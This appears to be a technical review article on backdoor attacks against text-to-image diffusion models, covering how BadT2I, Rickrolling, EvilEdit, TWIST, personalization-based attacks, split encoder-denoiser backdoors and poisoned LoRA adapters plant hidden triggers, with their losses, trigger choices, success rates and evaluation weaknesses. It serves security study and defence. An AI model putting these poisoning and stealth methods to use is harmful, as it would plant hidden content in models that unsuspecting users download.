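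In 2022 Chou, Chen and Ho published BadDiffusion, an attack on diffusion models that take no text prompt. They put the trigger into the random noise the model starts from, so only someone who controls that noise can activate the backdoor.

### Two goals in one loss

Zhai and colleagues call their attack BadT2I. They take two copies of the clean model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, and freeze one of them as a reference. The other copy trains on a weighted sum:

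$$L = \lambda L_{\text{backdoor}} + (1-\lambda) L_{\text{clean}}$$

In the simplest version, $L_{\text{backdoor}}$ is the ordinary training loss on mismatched pairs, in which the captions contain the trigger and the pictures show the target content. The other term uses captions without the trigger:

$$L_{\text{clean}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \hat{\epsilon}(z_t,t,c)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

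Here $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the noise that the frozen copy predicts. This term is zero when both copies predict the same noise, so it penalises any departure from the clean model, even one that would improve the picture. It resembles the rehearsal term in DreamBooth.

The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, only the clean term counts. The two copies already match, so training changes nothing and adds no backdoor. At 1, the model trains only on triggered captions. The loss then doesn't penalize target content when the trigger is missing, so the model may start drawing that content for everyone, which would reveal the attack.

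Zhai and colleagues used a weight of 0.5, but also tried other weights in an attack that adds a small patch to the image. With larger weights, the model reproduced the patch more accurately, and the FID hardly changed. When they dropped the frozen copy and mixed doctored pairs into the training data instead, the FID was worse and the patch less accurate. The clean term therefore helps the attacker on both measures, at least for this kind of backdoor.

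### Retraining the text encoder

The denoiser receives a prompt only as an embedding from the text encoder. If the encoder maps "a boat on a lake" to the embedding of "a portrait of a politician", an unmodified denoiser will draw the politician. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) used this for their attack in *Rickrolling the Artist*, retraining only the CLIP text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4.

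The training method used by Struppek and colleagues needs text but no pictures. A frozen clean encoder computes the embedding of the target text, and the backdoor term in the loss pulls the embeddings of triggered prompts towards it. A second term keeps the embeddings of ordinary captions close to those from the clean encoder. The researchers measured closeness by cosine similarity and gave the backdoor term a weight of 0.1 and the clean term a weight of 1.

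Most of their triggers are homoglyphs, characters from another alphabet that look like Latin ones. A Cyrillic "o" looks the same as a Latin "o", but computers store it as a different number.

Struppek and colleagues describe two types of attack. In a target prompt attack, the trigger makes the encoder ignore the rest of the prompt. In their example, a prompt for boats on a lake produces a picture of the singer Rick Astley. In a target attribute attack, the trigger changes only one aspect of the picture, for example by making it black and white. The second type may be harder to recognise as sabotage. The researchers also attached extra attributes to the plain word "male", and a user could easily mistake the result for a bias learned from the training data.

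Planting one backdoor took about 100 seconds on a single V100 processor. Struppek and colleagues used CLIP to compare the images with the target text rather than report an attack success rate, because they thought a single rate described the outcome poorly. With 32 target prompt backdoors in one encoder, the triggers still reliably produced the intended content, although the embeddings matched their targets less closely than with fewer backdoors. The encoder also got slightly worse at helping to classify photographs, where the clean version's accuracy was 69.82%.

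For some prompts, changing one character wasn't enough for the backdoor to take full effect, and traces of the original prompt could remain in the picture. Attribute attacks sometimes failed on celebrities, whose appearance the model didn't readily change.

A backdoor in the encoder also can't make the denoiser draw something it never learned. This might protect a town councillor who isn't in the training data, but it hardly protects a head of state, whose face appears there often. Struppek and colleagues note that removing a concept from the training data would defeat backdoors that target it, though they doubt that anyone can filter such large datasets reliably without human help.

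They also used the method for a benign purpose, mapping words associated with nudity to an empty text so that those words no longer produced explicit images. A prompt about taking a shower could still produce nudity because the denoiser retained the ability to generate it.

### Retraining the denoiser

BadT2I retrains the denoiser rather than the text encoder, which gives the attacker more control over the image. Its default trigger is a zero-width space, which takes up no room on the screen. Zhai and colleagues used this trigger for three kinds of backdoor.

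For the pixel backdoor, the researchers pasted a 128-by-128-pixel patch into the upper left corner of the training pictures. For the object backdoor, they collected 250 captioned pictures of each of two objects, such as dogs and cats. They changed "cat" to "dog" in the captions of the cat pictures and added the trigger. They then trained the model to predict, from the altered caption, the noise that a frozen copy of the model predicted from the original caption. The style backdoor works similarly, but the frozen copy receives the original caption with a phrase such as "watercolor painting" added, so the attacker doesn't need any pictures in that style.

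The results, all on Stable Diffusion 1.4, were as follows.

| Backdoor | Target content | Attack success rate | FID on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | None | Not applicable | 12.97 |
| Pixel | Landscape patch | 97.8% | 13.00 |
| Pixel | Drawn smile | 88.5% | 13.30 |
| Pixel | Letter M | 98.8% | 13.44 |
| Object | Dog becomes cat | 65.8% | 12.75 |
| Object | Motorbike becomes bicycle | 73.0% | 12.95 |
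| Style | Black and white photo | 75.7% | 13.16 |
| Style | Watercolour | 60.1% | 13.25 |
| Style | Oil painting | 64.9% | 13.16 |

Even the worst pixel backdoor worked better than the best object and style backdoors. Pixel backdoors stopped improving after about 2,000 training steps, while object and style backdoors took about 8,000. Zhai and colleagues conclude that these models learn pixels faster than meaning.

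A likely reason is that the patch is the same every time, so the model can memorise it and its position, whatever the prompt describes. A cat that replaces a dog has to appear in the dog's place with the right pose and lighting, while the word "dog" in the prompt still steers the model towards drawing a dog. The attention maps, which show where in the picture a word has most influence, fit this explanation. In the pixel backdoor, the trigger acted mainly on the corner with the patch. In the object backdoor, it acted on the parts that distinguish a cat from a dog, such as the nose, whiskers and ears. In the style backdoor, it acted on the whole image.

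Part of the gap may come from the scoring. Zhai and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each type of backdoor, and detecting a patch is easier than judging whether a picture looks enough like an oil painting.

The object backdoor generalized beyond swapping two words. A triggered prompt with "puppy" produced a kitten, although "puppy" never appeared in the backdoor training. An attacker who targets "dog" may therefore also affect users who write about puppies.

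The figures for objects and styles are more relevant to political and explicit images than the 98.8% for a letter M, because such images depend on meaning. Even a rate of 65.8% is high enough to embarrass a user who generates a few dozen images.

### Writing the association into the weights

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *EvilEdit*, skip training altogether. Their attack rewrites the key and value matrices in the denoiser's cross-attention layers. If the trigger's key and value match those of the target, the denoiser treats the two alike. For each of these matrices $W$, they look for a replacement $W^*$ that minimises

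$$\lVert W^*c_{tr} - Wc_{ta}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert W^*-W\rVert_F^2$$

where $c_{tr}$ is the embedding of the trigger and $c_{ta}$ that of the target. The left half measures how far the trigger's new projection is from the target's old one. The right half adds up the squares of all the changes to the matrix. These are the same two goals as in BadT2I, but here a larger $\lambda$ protects the original model.

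This problem can be solved exactly with a formula, like finding the best straight line through a set of points. The attacker can calculate the new weights directly, without captions, pictures or training steps.

Wang and colleagues edited Stable Diffusion 1.5 so that the trigger "beautiful cat" would produce a zebra, and all 1,000 images they generated with it passed as zebras. The edit took one second and changed 2.2% of the denoiser's weights. The FID on ordinary prompts was 16.29, against 16.16 for the clean model. They say a consumer graphics card is enough, but they list an A800 with 80 GB of memory in their set-up, which few hobbyists own.

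The edit also shifts the projection of every other embedding in proportion to its overlap with the trigger's embedding. The embedding of "cat" overlaps substantially with that of "beautiful cat", so a user who asks for a plain cat may also get the target. Wang and colleagues addressed this by adding terms that preserve the original projection of each word in the phrase. Without these terms, either word alone could activate the backdoor. Zhai and colleagues had a similar problem when they built a trigger from common words.

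The method can also ruin the model. When Wang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.001, the backdoor worked but the edited model no longer handled ordinary prompts properly. They also put five backdoors into one model, and these still succeeded 99.5% of the time. But each one moved the model further from the clean version, so adding enough of them would make it useless.

#### One layer of the text encoder

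A 2025 attack applies the same idea to the text encoder. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *TWIST*, change the weights of a single layer by adding the product of two vectors, $uv^T$. For an input $x$, the layer's output becomes

$$Ex + \langle v,x\rangle u$$

where $E$ is the layer's original weight matrix and $\langle v,x\rangle$ measures how well the input matches $v$. If the match is close, the layer adds a large amount of $u$, which moves the embedding towards the target. If there is almost no match, the output stays as it was.

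Li and colleagues call the attack training-free, although their program runs up to 100 rounds of optimisation to find the right change, which takes about 25 seconds. It needs no dataset and changes only about 2.4 million weights, an eighth as many as EvilEdit. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it succeeded 91% of the time on average. Editing the encoder's seventh layer worked best, and edits near the beginning or end of the encoder were much less effective.

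Li and colleagues also tried it on newer models, with "dog" as the trigger and a cat as the target. It succeeded 98% of the time on both Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, and 95% on FLUX.1. The FLUX.1 result matters most for current models, because its denoiser is a transformer and the researchers attacked T5, a text encoder quite different from CLIP. The attack also damaged FLUX.1 more, raising its FID by 3.27 (from 29.48 to 32.75), compared with at most 1.14 on the Stable Diffusion models. No one has published a test of any attack described so far on FLUX.2 klein or Krea 2, whose text encoders are language models with billions of weights. Editing one layer of such an encoder may work just as well, but the FLUX.1 results don't show that.

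### What happens when other researchers run the attacks

Developers of an attack have an incentive to choose settings in which it does well. Wang et al. and Li et al. each tested older attacks alongside their own on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which provides a partial check.

| Attack | Weights changed | Time | Success in the EvilEdit tests | Success in the TWIST tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 123 million | About 1 minute | 98.4% | 90.35% |
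| BadT2I | 860 million | About 12 hours | 47.5% | Not run |
| EvilEdit | 19.2 million | 1 second | 100% | 12.75% |
| TWIST | 2.4 million | 25 seconds | Not yet published | 91% |

The two results for EvilEdit can't both hold in general. Wang and colleagues measured success with one trigger-target pair and one sentence, "a photo of a beautiful cat". Li and colleagues used several pairs and 50 sentences. They suspect that matching the matrices is numerically unstable and therefore works for only some targets. In their test with "dog" and "cat", EvilEdit never succeeded on Stable Diffusion 1.5. It also raised the FID by only 0.06, less than any other attack they ran, but a backdoor that rarely works is unlikely to damage image quality.

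They had an interest in making a rival method look weak, and they may not have tuned it as carefully as their own. Even so, the claim of 100% in one second needs to be confirmed on more triggers before anyone relies on it.

Rickrolling did well in both sets of tests but didn't transfer reliably to other models. Li and colleagues measured 0% on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 79% on SDXL. Struppek and colleagues had expected other encoders to be similarly vulnerable. TWIST's results suggest they are, though apparently not always to the same attack with the same settings.

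*STEDiff* describes backdoor attacks by fine-tuning as typically requiring a lot of time and memory. This fits BadT2I, which took more than 43,000 seconds in Wang and colleagues' test, but not Rickrolling, which also retrains a whole component and took about a minute. The resources required therefore won't deter many attackers if the model can already draw the target. Teaching it something new requires pictures, and personalization is a way to do that with few resources.

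### Whether ordinary pictures stay the same

Most of these papers cite an FID calculated on about 10,000 captions as evidence that ordinary output stays intact. The FID changes little after a backdoor is added, and sometimes it improves. Models with BadT2I's object backdoors scored slightly better than the clean model. Struppek and colleagues were surprised to find that the FID improved as they added more target prompt backdoors to an encoder.

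FID averages over the whole set of images, so a severe fault in a narrow area may barely change it. In an extreme case from the TWIST experiments, the trigger was the word "dog" itself, and every test image that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated from prompts with that word showed a cat. Anyone who asked for a dog would soon notice the fault. Yet the FID rose only from 23.80 to 24.44, because most captions in its test set have nothing to do with dogs.

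FID also varies between laboratories far more than any of these backdoors changed it. Clean Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 12.97 in Zhai and colleagues' tests, 17.05 in Struppek and colleagues', and 23.70 in Li and colleagues'. A user who measures an FID of 17 for a downloaded checkpoint therefore cannot tell from that score whether it has a backdoor.

A stricter test is to give the clean and backdoored models the same prompt and starting noise, then compare the two images. Wang and colleagues did this with LPIPS, a measure of visual difference that is 0 for identical pictures, and got 0.16 for EvilEdit, 0.20 for Rickrolling and 0.22 for BadT2I. The backdoors therefore do change ordinary pictures, but a user who has only the backdoored model can't see this because the pictures still match their prompts.

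#### Damage around the target

Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, looked for damage in prompts close in meaning to the target content, where they thought it most likely. They mostly studied the Rickrolling attack on Stable Diffusion 1.4. In one experiment, the trigger was meant to make pictures black and white, but the poisoned encoder also failed on some prompts that asked for that style without the trigger. For example, "A black and white photo of a cat" produced a cat in colour.

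To measure how far a prompt's embedding had moved, they compared the clean encoder $f_{\text{clean}}$ with the backdoored one $f_{\text{bd}}$:

$$\text{drift}(x) = 1 - \cos\big(f_{\text{clean}}(x), f_{\text{bd}}(x)\big)$$

One experiment compared 120 prompts that asked for black and white pictures in different words with 120 matched prompts that asked for plain photos. On average, the black and white prompts drifted 9.43 times as far as the plain ones. The ratio was 3.17 when the target was blurry pictures and 1.50 when it was dogs.

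A ratio can be large even when both numbers are tiny, so Chen and Zhu also compared the images' CLIP scores, using a clean copy of CLIP. The backdoored model scored significantly worse on black and white prompts than on plain ones ($p < 0.001$), and scores for some prompts fell by about a third. There was no significant difference for dogs ($p = 0.83$).

They argue that the worst-affected dog prompts still show hidden damage, but their figures support this only weakly. The score at the bottom 5% mark had fallen by 0.0261 for dog prompts and by 0.0229 for unrelated ones. At the bottom 1% mark, it had fallen slightly less for dog prompts (0.0415) than for unrelated ones (0.0423). There is good evidence that styles drift, but only weak evidence that objects do.

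Their explanation starts from the conflict between the two loss terms. The backdoor term drags triggered prompts of every kind towards one point in the embedding space, while the clean term tries to keep that point where it was. The surrounding area has to absorb the strain. If $x_0$ is the target and $\delta$ a small change in meaning, the shift $\Delta f$ in the embedding is roughly

$$\Delta f(x_0+\delta) \approx \Delta f(x_0) + J\delta$$

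The shift at the target stays small, but the matrix $J$ describes how fast the distortion grows as the wording moves away from the target. Chen and Zhu estimated this rate from sets of similar prompts and found it higher near the target style than elsewhere. Another likely cause is that few of the random captions in the clean term mention black and white photography, so training does little to protect such prompts.

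The damage depends on how the attacker plants the backdoor. Chen and Zhu repeated the black and white test with a backdoor made by textual inversion, which does not change the encoder's network. Apart from a few outliers, the scores for related and unrelated prompts were nearly the same. They did not test attacks on the denoiser, so it is still unclear whether BadT2I or EvilEdit causes similar drift.

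Ordinary output therefore doesn't always stay intact, but it stays intact enough for the attacker. In these experiments, images from prompts unrelated to the trigger and the target changed very little. If the same pattern holds for faces, a backdoor that produces a politician would unintentionally damage mostly other images of politicians, which a user making pictures of her dog has no reason to request.

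## Implanting a backdoor with a handful of images

BadT2I needed 500 captioned pictures to make a model draw a generic cat in place of a dog. A publisher who wants one particular face or object has to teach the model that subject, which personalization already does from a few photos. Huang and colleagues turned personalization into an attack by changing only the photos, so that they showed something other than what the captions named.

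In the main example, the caption phrase is "beautiful car" and the photos show a Chow Chow, a fluffy breed of dog. After training on these pairs, the model produces the dog when prompted for an oil painting of a beautiful car or for a beautiful car floating in the sea. Without the word "beautiful", both prompts still produce cars.

### A new word or old words

Huang and colleagues tried the attack with textual inversion and DreamBooth. The two methods store the association in different places, which explains most of the results.

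With textual inversion, the publisher adds the whole phrase "beautiful car" to the dictionary as a single new entry with its own vector $v$. Training then looks for the value of $v$ that makes the frozen denoiser draw the dog:

$$v^* = \arg\min_{v}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c(v))\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $z_t$ comes from the dog photos and $c(v)$ is the embedding of a caption that contains the new entry. Huang and colleagues call this a nouveau-token attack.

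With DreamBooth, "beautiful" and "car" remain two ordinary words with a fixed embedding $c$, and training changes the denoiser's weights $\theta$ instead:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,t,c)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

This is their legacy-token attack.

In the first formula, $v$ affects a picture only if the prompt contains the phrase. Any other prompt uses the original vectors and the original denoiser, so its output can't change. The new entry also has no established meaning that training must overcome. Both facts help the attacker. A small drawback for the attacker is that the tokenizer has to find the exact phrase, so a prompt for "a beautiful red car" should still produce a car, though Huang and colleagues didn't report trying such a prompt.

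In the second formula, every prediction depends on $\theta$, so training on the dog photos can alter the output for any prompt. The denoiser has also already learned from many pictures that "car" means a car, and now the same embedding has to stand for a dog as well. Huang and colleagues argue that because of this conflict, the model draws either a car or the dog at random.

Their explanation accounts for the failures but not for the damage to images from other prompts. All the training photos show the dog, so a model that draws the dog for every prompt has as low a loss as one that draws it only for "beautiful car". DreamBooth's rehearsal term is meant to limit this kind of drift, but Huang and colleagues don't mention using it.

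### How often each form worked

The researchers used four to six photos of each target object and a single V100 processor. For each trigger, they used CLIP to evaluate 100 images, all generated from one prompt, such as "A photo of a [V] car".

Textual inversion scored between 0.99 and 1.00 for all five targets in the main experiment, with both "[V] car" and "[V] fridge" as the trigger. DreamBooth's scores varied much more. With "[V] car" it scored 0.99 for a can, 0.85 for a backpack, 0.77 for a dog, 0.74 for a clock and 0.44 for a bowl of berries. With "[V] fridge" it scored 0.89 for the backpack and at least 0.98 for the other four targets.

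An appendix extends the test to 15 targets. Over the 30 combinations, textual inversion averages 99.3% and DreamBooth about 92%, so DreamBooth looks less erratic than in the main experiment. Nearly all of DreamBooth's failures involve "[V] car", where it averages 85%, compared with 99% for "[V] fridge". Cars are probably far more common than fridges in the model's original training images, which would make "car" harder to overwrite.

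The 92% is misleading because many of these models had stopped working properly. Huang and colleagues prompted ten poisoned models of each kind for ordinary objects, without the trigger, and counted how often CLIP recognised the right object. The averages below leave out models whose target was the object being tested.

| Object in the prompt | Clean model | Textual inversion | DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|
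| Backpack | 98% | 99% | 9% |
| Bowl | 100% | 99% | 21% |
| Can | 96% | 99% | 42% |
| Clock | 100% | 100% | 41% |
| Dog | 100% | 100% | 43% |
| Car | 100% | 99% | 21% |
| Fridge | 94% | 99% | 6% |

The version that Huang and colleagues published at the AAAI conference gives higher DreamBooth averages for some objects, such as 27% for backpacks. That average includes the models that had learned to draw backpacks, which naturally pass a test for backpacks.

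The model trained to draw a dog for "[V] fridge" had a perfect success rate, but it also failed on all 100 prompts for a backpack and on every prompt for a bowl, a can or a plain fridge. It had most likely learned to draw the dog whatever the prompt, so its perfect score is not evidence of a backdoor, and a user would quickly notice the fault.

The model trained to draw berries for "[V] car" did so 44 times out of 100, but when prompted for a plain car, it produced a recognisable one only once. Huang and colleagues don't list the labels that CLIP could choose from in the plain-car test, so the two figures may not be directly comparable. Either way, leaving out the trigger did not make the model draw cars normally.

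The good results for textual inversion mainly confirm that the program worked as intended, because without the trigger, all ten poisoned models should be identical to the clean one. The test also gives a useful estimate of how much FID varies by chance. The FID for cans ranged from 15.91 to 17.87 across the ten models, although only the random starting noise should have differed.

#### Whether it is the right dog

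The CLIP scores can't show whether the dogs were the Chow Chow. The evidence for a likeness is a set of sample pictures, including some of a well-known president whom the model had probably seen in training.

Textual inversion leaves the denoiser frozen, so it may produce only a rough likeness of a face the model has never seen. DreamBooth can teach the denoiser such a face, but in these experiments it ruined most of the model. An attacker targeting a private individual would therefore have to choose between a good likeness and a hidden backdoor, unless a more careful form of DreamBooth avoids the damage.

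### Which phrases worked as triggers

Before counting successes, Huang and colleagues compared different identifiers by looking at sample images for the prompt "a photo of a … on a road". They gave no scores for this comparison.

The researchers first used textual inversion to make a single new word, "[V]", mean a particular can. Both "[V]" and "[V] can" produced the can, but "[V] car" produced cars with a surface like the can's. A single new word's vector mixes with the words around it, so a user who combines it with something else may see traces of the target.

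Making the whole phrase one entry removed this problem. When "[V] dog" stood for the can, "[V] can" did not produce that can, and prompts for ordinary dogs and cans gave normal images. "Beautiful car" worked equally well and contains no odd characters. Longer phrases are also possible. In the appendix, "small nice cat" produces a toy duck, while "small cat" still produces a cat. The researchers skipped phrases such as "dog [V]" because they considered them an unnatural way to name an object.

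The DreamBooth results were messier. "Beautiful car" produced the dog only some of the time, and both "beautiful" and "car" changed their meaning when used alone. Pairing "car" with the rare word "[V]" doesn't seem to have protected the ordinary word either. After that kind of training, only 15 of 100 prompts for a plain car produced one. The sample images suggested that "[V]" had absorbed most of the association and that ordinary cars were unharmed, but a hundred images are better evidence than a few samples.

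### How few pictures are enough

Huang and colleagues write that the attack needs only a few pictures, or even one. They tested this with sets of six images, of which between one and six showed the target dog. The clean model generated the rest to match the caption, such as cars for "[V] car".

| Dog photos in the set of six | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion, "[V] car" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
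| Textual inversion, "[V] fridge" | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| DreamBooth, "[V] car" | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| DreamBooth, "[V] fridge" | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

One or two dog photos had almost no effect. The loss is an average over the whole set, so four or five pictures of cars outweigh them. Slipping a single wrong photo into another person's set would probably achieve nothing.

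A publisher has no reason to include any cars, and a single dog photo might well work without other images competing with it, though the model could also learn the photo's background or the dog's pose as part of the subject. Huang and colleagues did not test a single photo on its own, so their evidence supports "four to six images" but not "even one".

### The comparison with BadT2I

The main claim is that the textual-inversion form succeeds 99.3% of the time, compared with 69.4% for BadT2I. The BadT2I figure is an average over its two object backdoors and comes from another experiment with a different task and judge.

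Zhai and colleagues used captions of real photographs, which often describe a whole scene, while Huang and colleagues used one short sentence naming a single object. Zhai's classifier was right a little over 90% of the time. Huang's images were also easier to judge, because a car looks much less like a dog than a cat does.

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in *BackdoorDM* by running nine attacks themselves. Five of these replace one object with another, and the researchers tested all five on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the same task, turning a dog into a cat. They used GPT-4o, a multimodal model from OpenAI, to check whether each image contained a cat and how much of the rest of the prompt appeared in it. They also checked the images with ViT, a standard image classifier that has to pick one label from a fixed list.

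| Attack | Success (GPT-4o) | Success (ViT) | Rest of the prompt kept | Poisoned examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | 88.7% | 76.3% | 30.3% | 6 | 39 minutes |
| DreamBooth | 51.3% | 43.3% | 60.2% | 6 | 44 minutes |
| BadT2I | 40.3% | 24.8% | 82.2% | 500 | 3 hours 51 minutes |
| EvilEdit | 61.1% | 37.1% | 85.3% | 0 | 17 seconds |
| Rickrolling | 96.8% | 95.4% | 5.5% | 25,600 | 5 minutes |

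Textual inversion beat BadT2I by a wider margin than Huang and colleagues claimed, although both scored lower than in their developers' tests. The experiment also supports the claim that the attack takes only tens of minutes on one processor.

Textual inversion's weakness, shown in the fourth column, is that it kept less than a third of what else the prompt asked for. A user who asks for a beautiful car outside her shop may get the dog without the shop. This hardly matters to an attacker who only wants to shock, but it matters more to one who wants the picture to pass as the model's ordinary style or bias.

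Lin and colleagues also confirmed that the two forms differ in how much they change the images produced from ordinary prompts. The LPIPS difference from the clean model's images was 0.0055 for textual inversion, close to the expected zero, and 0.5877 for DreamBooth, the largest among the five attacks. The researchers conclude that an attack works better if it modifies fewer weights. That fits these two methods but isn't a general rule, because Rickrolling retrains a whole text encoder and had the highest success rate.

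### What later work adds

*When LoRA Betrays* (2026), which proposes a rival attack, criticises the personalization attacks for often using conspicuous triggers and needing a lot of computing power. The first criticism is fair for the trigger "[V]" but not for "beautiful car". On computing power, 39 minutes is long compared with EvilEdit's 17 seconds, but it wouldn't stop anyone who owns a suitable graphics card.

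There is less evidence on newer models. Huang and colleagues describe the parts of the Stable Diffusion model they attacked but don't give its version. Lin and colleagues found that most of the text-to-image attacks they tried worked less well on Stable Diffusion 2.0 than on 1.5, and suggest that 2.0's more diverse training data made it more robust. Stable Diffusion 3 has three text encoders, and *Tuning Just Enough* (2026) describes backdoors in such models as largely unexplored. Its experiments use the Rickrolling method. A publisher using textual inversion on such a model might have to add the phrase to more than one dictionary, and it is unclear how well the attack would work if one encoder still processed the words normally.

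Huang and colleagues also never fine-tuned a poisoned model further, in the main experiments or the appendix, even though the victim in their scenario is a user who does. Their results therefore cover only the model as uploaded.

Researchers who build defences still test them against this attack. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) includes the DreamBooth form, with a trigger that turns a dog into a particular dog toy. Huang and colleagues themselves consider this form unsuitable for an attack. A defence that catches it could still miss the textual-inversion form, which leaves the denoiser unchanged.

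## Backdoors in adapters, separate components and loading code

The attacks described so far put a complete backdoor into one checkpoint from one publisher. But the dog owner might take her denoiser from one account, a text encoder that understands anime terms from another and a watercolour adapter from a third, then run them with code she found on GitHub. Each of these publishers can change her pictures, so she has to trust all of them.

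Using parts from more publishers raises the chance that one is malicious, though this effect alone is modest. If one part in a thousand had a backdoor (an invented number), a user who combined five parts would have about a 0.5% chance of getting at least one. Testing is a bigger problem, because she could try each part with an otherwise clean model, find nothing wrong, and still get the target content when she combines them.

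### A backdoor split between text encoder and denoiser

*Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on people who download a model's text encoder and denoiser separately. In its example, a developer wants a model that knows anime terms and imitates the look of Midjourney, a commercial image generator. The developer combines an anime version of CLIP, the text encoder, with the denoiser from Openjourney, a community model, and the attacker has poisoned both.

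The attack, CBACT2I, connects a poisoned encoder and a poisoned denoiser through a fixed artificial vector. When the prompt contains the trigger, the encoder replaces one of the embedding's vectors with this one, and the denoiser has been trained to generate the target content whenever it receives it. The attack needs both poisoned parts, because a clean encoder never produces the vector and a clean denoiser has not been trained to respond to it.

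Jiang and colleagues train the encoder on a loss with two halves, much like the losses in earlier attacks:

$$L_E = \alpha\,\text{Dist}\big(E_B(y_{tr}),\,e_{tr}\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\text{Dist}\big(E_B(y),\,E_N(y)\big)$$

Here $E_B$ is the poisoned encoder and $E_N$ a clean one, $y_{tr}$ is a prompt with the trigger and $y$ one without, and $e_{tr}$ is the marked embedding. Dist is the mean squared difference, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the terms. The denoiser's loss has the same structure, in that the denoiser must predict the noise for the target picture when given a marked embedding and match a clean denoiser otherwise. The two training runs only need to use the same mark, so the researchers could run them in parallel, in about an hour on one graphics processor.

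Unlike Rickrolling, CBACT2I leaves most of the embedding unchanged. The similarity between embeddings with and without the trigger was 0.26 for Rickrolling and 0.93 for CBACT2I. An ordinary denoiser therefore still receives most of what the user asked for. Splitting the backdoor also lets the attacker train the denoiser to produce one exact picture, which an attack on the encoder alone can't do.

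Most of the tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4, with a Cyrillic "a" or the word "McDonald" as the trigger. When the target was a preset cartoon, the researchers compared the output with it using SSIM, a structural similarity score that is 1 for identical images. With the encoder and denoiser both poisoned, the score was about 0.95 for "McDonald" and 0.94 for the Cyrillic letter. With the poisoned denoiser and a clean encoder, it fell to 0.11, which two unrelated pictures can easily score. When the target was the style of Van Gogh, the attack succeeded 94% of the time with either trigger.

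The similarity score of 0.11 is for a clean encoder with a poisoned denoiser. For a poisoned encoder with a clean denoiser, Jiang and colleagues show sample pictures but give no score. The clean denoiser can't draw a cartoon it has never learned, but the unfamiliar vector from the poisoned encoder might still distort the picture.

They also combined three encoders with three denoisers, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and an anime model, and the similarity stayed between 0.93 and 0.96. These parts are all closely related, so the result doesn't show that the attack would work on a model that uses a language model as its text encoder.

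Other targets were closer to what a real attacker might want. In 100 images per target, GPT-4o detected a Tesla logo on 94% of electric cars, blood in 98% of dog pictures, and a white doctor in 97% of doctor pictures. The doctor figure is hard to interpret without the clean model's rate, because that model also draws some doctors as white.

If the dog owner downloads a whole checkpoint from the attacker, she gets both halves and therefore the full backdoor. Training only the denoiser would leave the encoder's half unchanged. If she replaces the encoder with the original CLIP, the mark never appears, so the denoiser's half has nothing to respond to. Splitting the backdoor also means fewer victims, since people have to choose both parts. Jiang and colleagues accept this because their attack is meant to control who is affected, not to reach as many people as possible.

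### Poisoned LoRA files

A backdoor is more likely to reach the dog owner through an adapter than through a separate text encoder, because most of what people publish on Civitai is adapters. She can add an adapter to the checkpoint she already uses, so the attacker doesn't have to persuade her to switch checkpoints.

Mixing mismatched pictures into ordinary LoRA training hardly works. *When LoRA Betrays* reports success rates of about 5% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL with 30% of the training set poisoned. Chen and colleagues poisoned 20% and had success rates of about 1% or less. *When LoRA Betrays* attributes the low rates to a conflict between similar phrases. The embeddings of "car" and "cool car" are close together, so it is hard to train a small adapter to give them unrelated meanings.

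The share of poisoned pictures may matter just as much, as it did in Huang and colleagues' mixed sets of photos. A publisher could poison more of the training set, but the adapter would then learn less of the subject or style that people download it for.

The attack in *When LoRA Betrays*, called MasqLoRA, deals with the conflict by moving the trigger's embedding directly. Alongside ordinary training on pictures, it minimises

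$$(1-s_p)^2 + (1+s_n)^2$$

where $s_p$ is the cosine similarity between the trigger's embedding and that of the target, such as "cat", and $s_n$ is its similarity to the original concept, "car". The loss is lowest when the trigger points the same way as "cat" and directly away from "car". If this term gets too much weight, prompts for a plain car start to produce cats as well.

With "cool car" as the trigger and cats, dogs or planes as targets, MasqLoRA succeeded 99.8% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6% on SDXL. The researchers generated every triggered image from the same prompt, "a photo of a cool car", so these rates are weak evidence of how the attack performs with longer prompts. When they loaded four poisoned adapters at once, the success rate fell to 91.6% for object backdoors, and from 81.4% to 65.5% for adapters that teach an art style.

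#### Adapters that people merge and pass on

Chen and colleagues built two versions of an attack they call PoisonLoRA. In one, an everyday word in the prompt, such as "sportswear", adds a brand logo or a phishing address to the picture, so users can trigger the backdoor by accident. The researchers train a new adapter to imitate a popular one while also training it on a few doctored images.

In the other version, a password known to the attacker unlocks sexual or bloody images. The attacker uses the same kind of edit as EvilEdit to make the denoiser treat the password as an explicit word. The edit takes about 17 seconds and needs no pictures. A user is unlikely to type the password by accident, so the more likely victim is a website that lets strangers generate images with the adapter.

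The researchers made all the poisoned adapters on DreamShaper, a popular community checkpoint, and tested 20 combinations of adapter and target with 500 images each. Success rates ranged from 84.8% to 100% and averaged 93%, lower than the "approximately 100%" in their abstract. Adapters made on DreamShaper also worked on three other community checkpoints, with success rates of 94% to 100%.

The backdoor's success rate depends heavily on how strongly a user applies the adapter. In three of the four scenarios, the rate with one adapter rose from near zero at half strength to over 90% at full strength. Someone who applies an adapter at low strength may therefore weaken the backdoor without knowing it is there.

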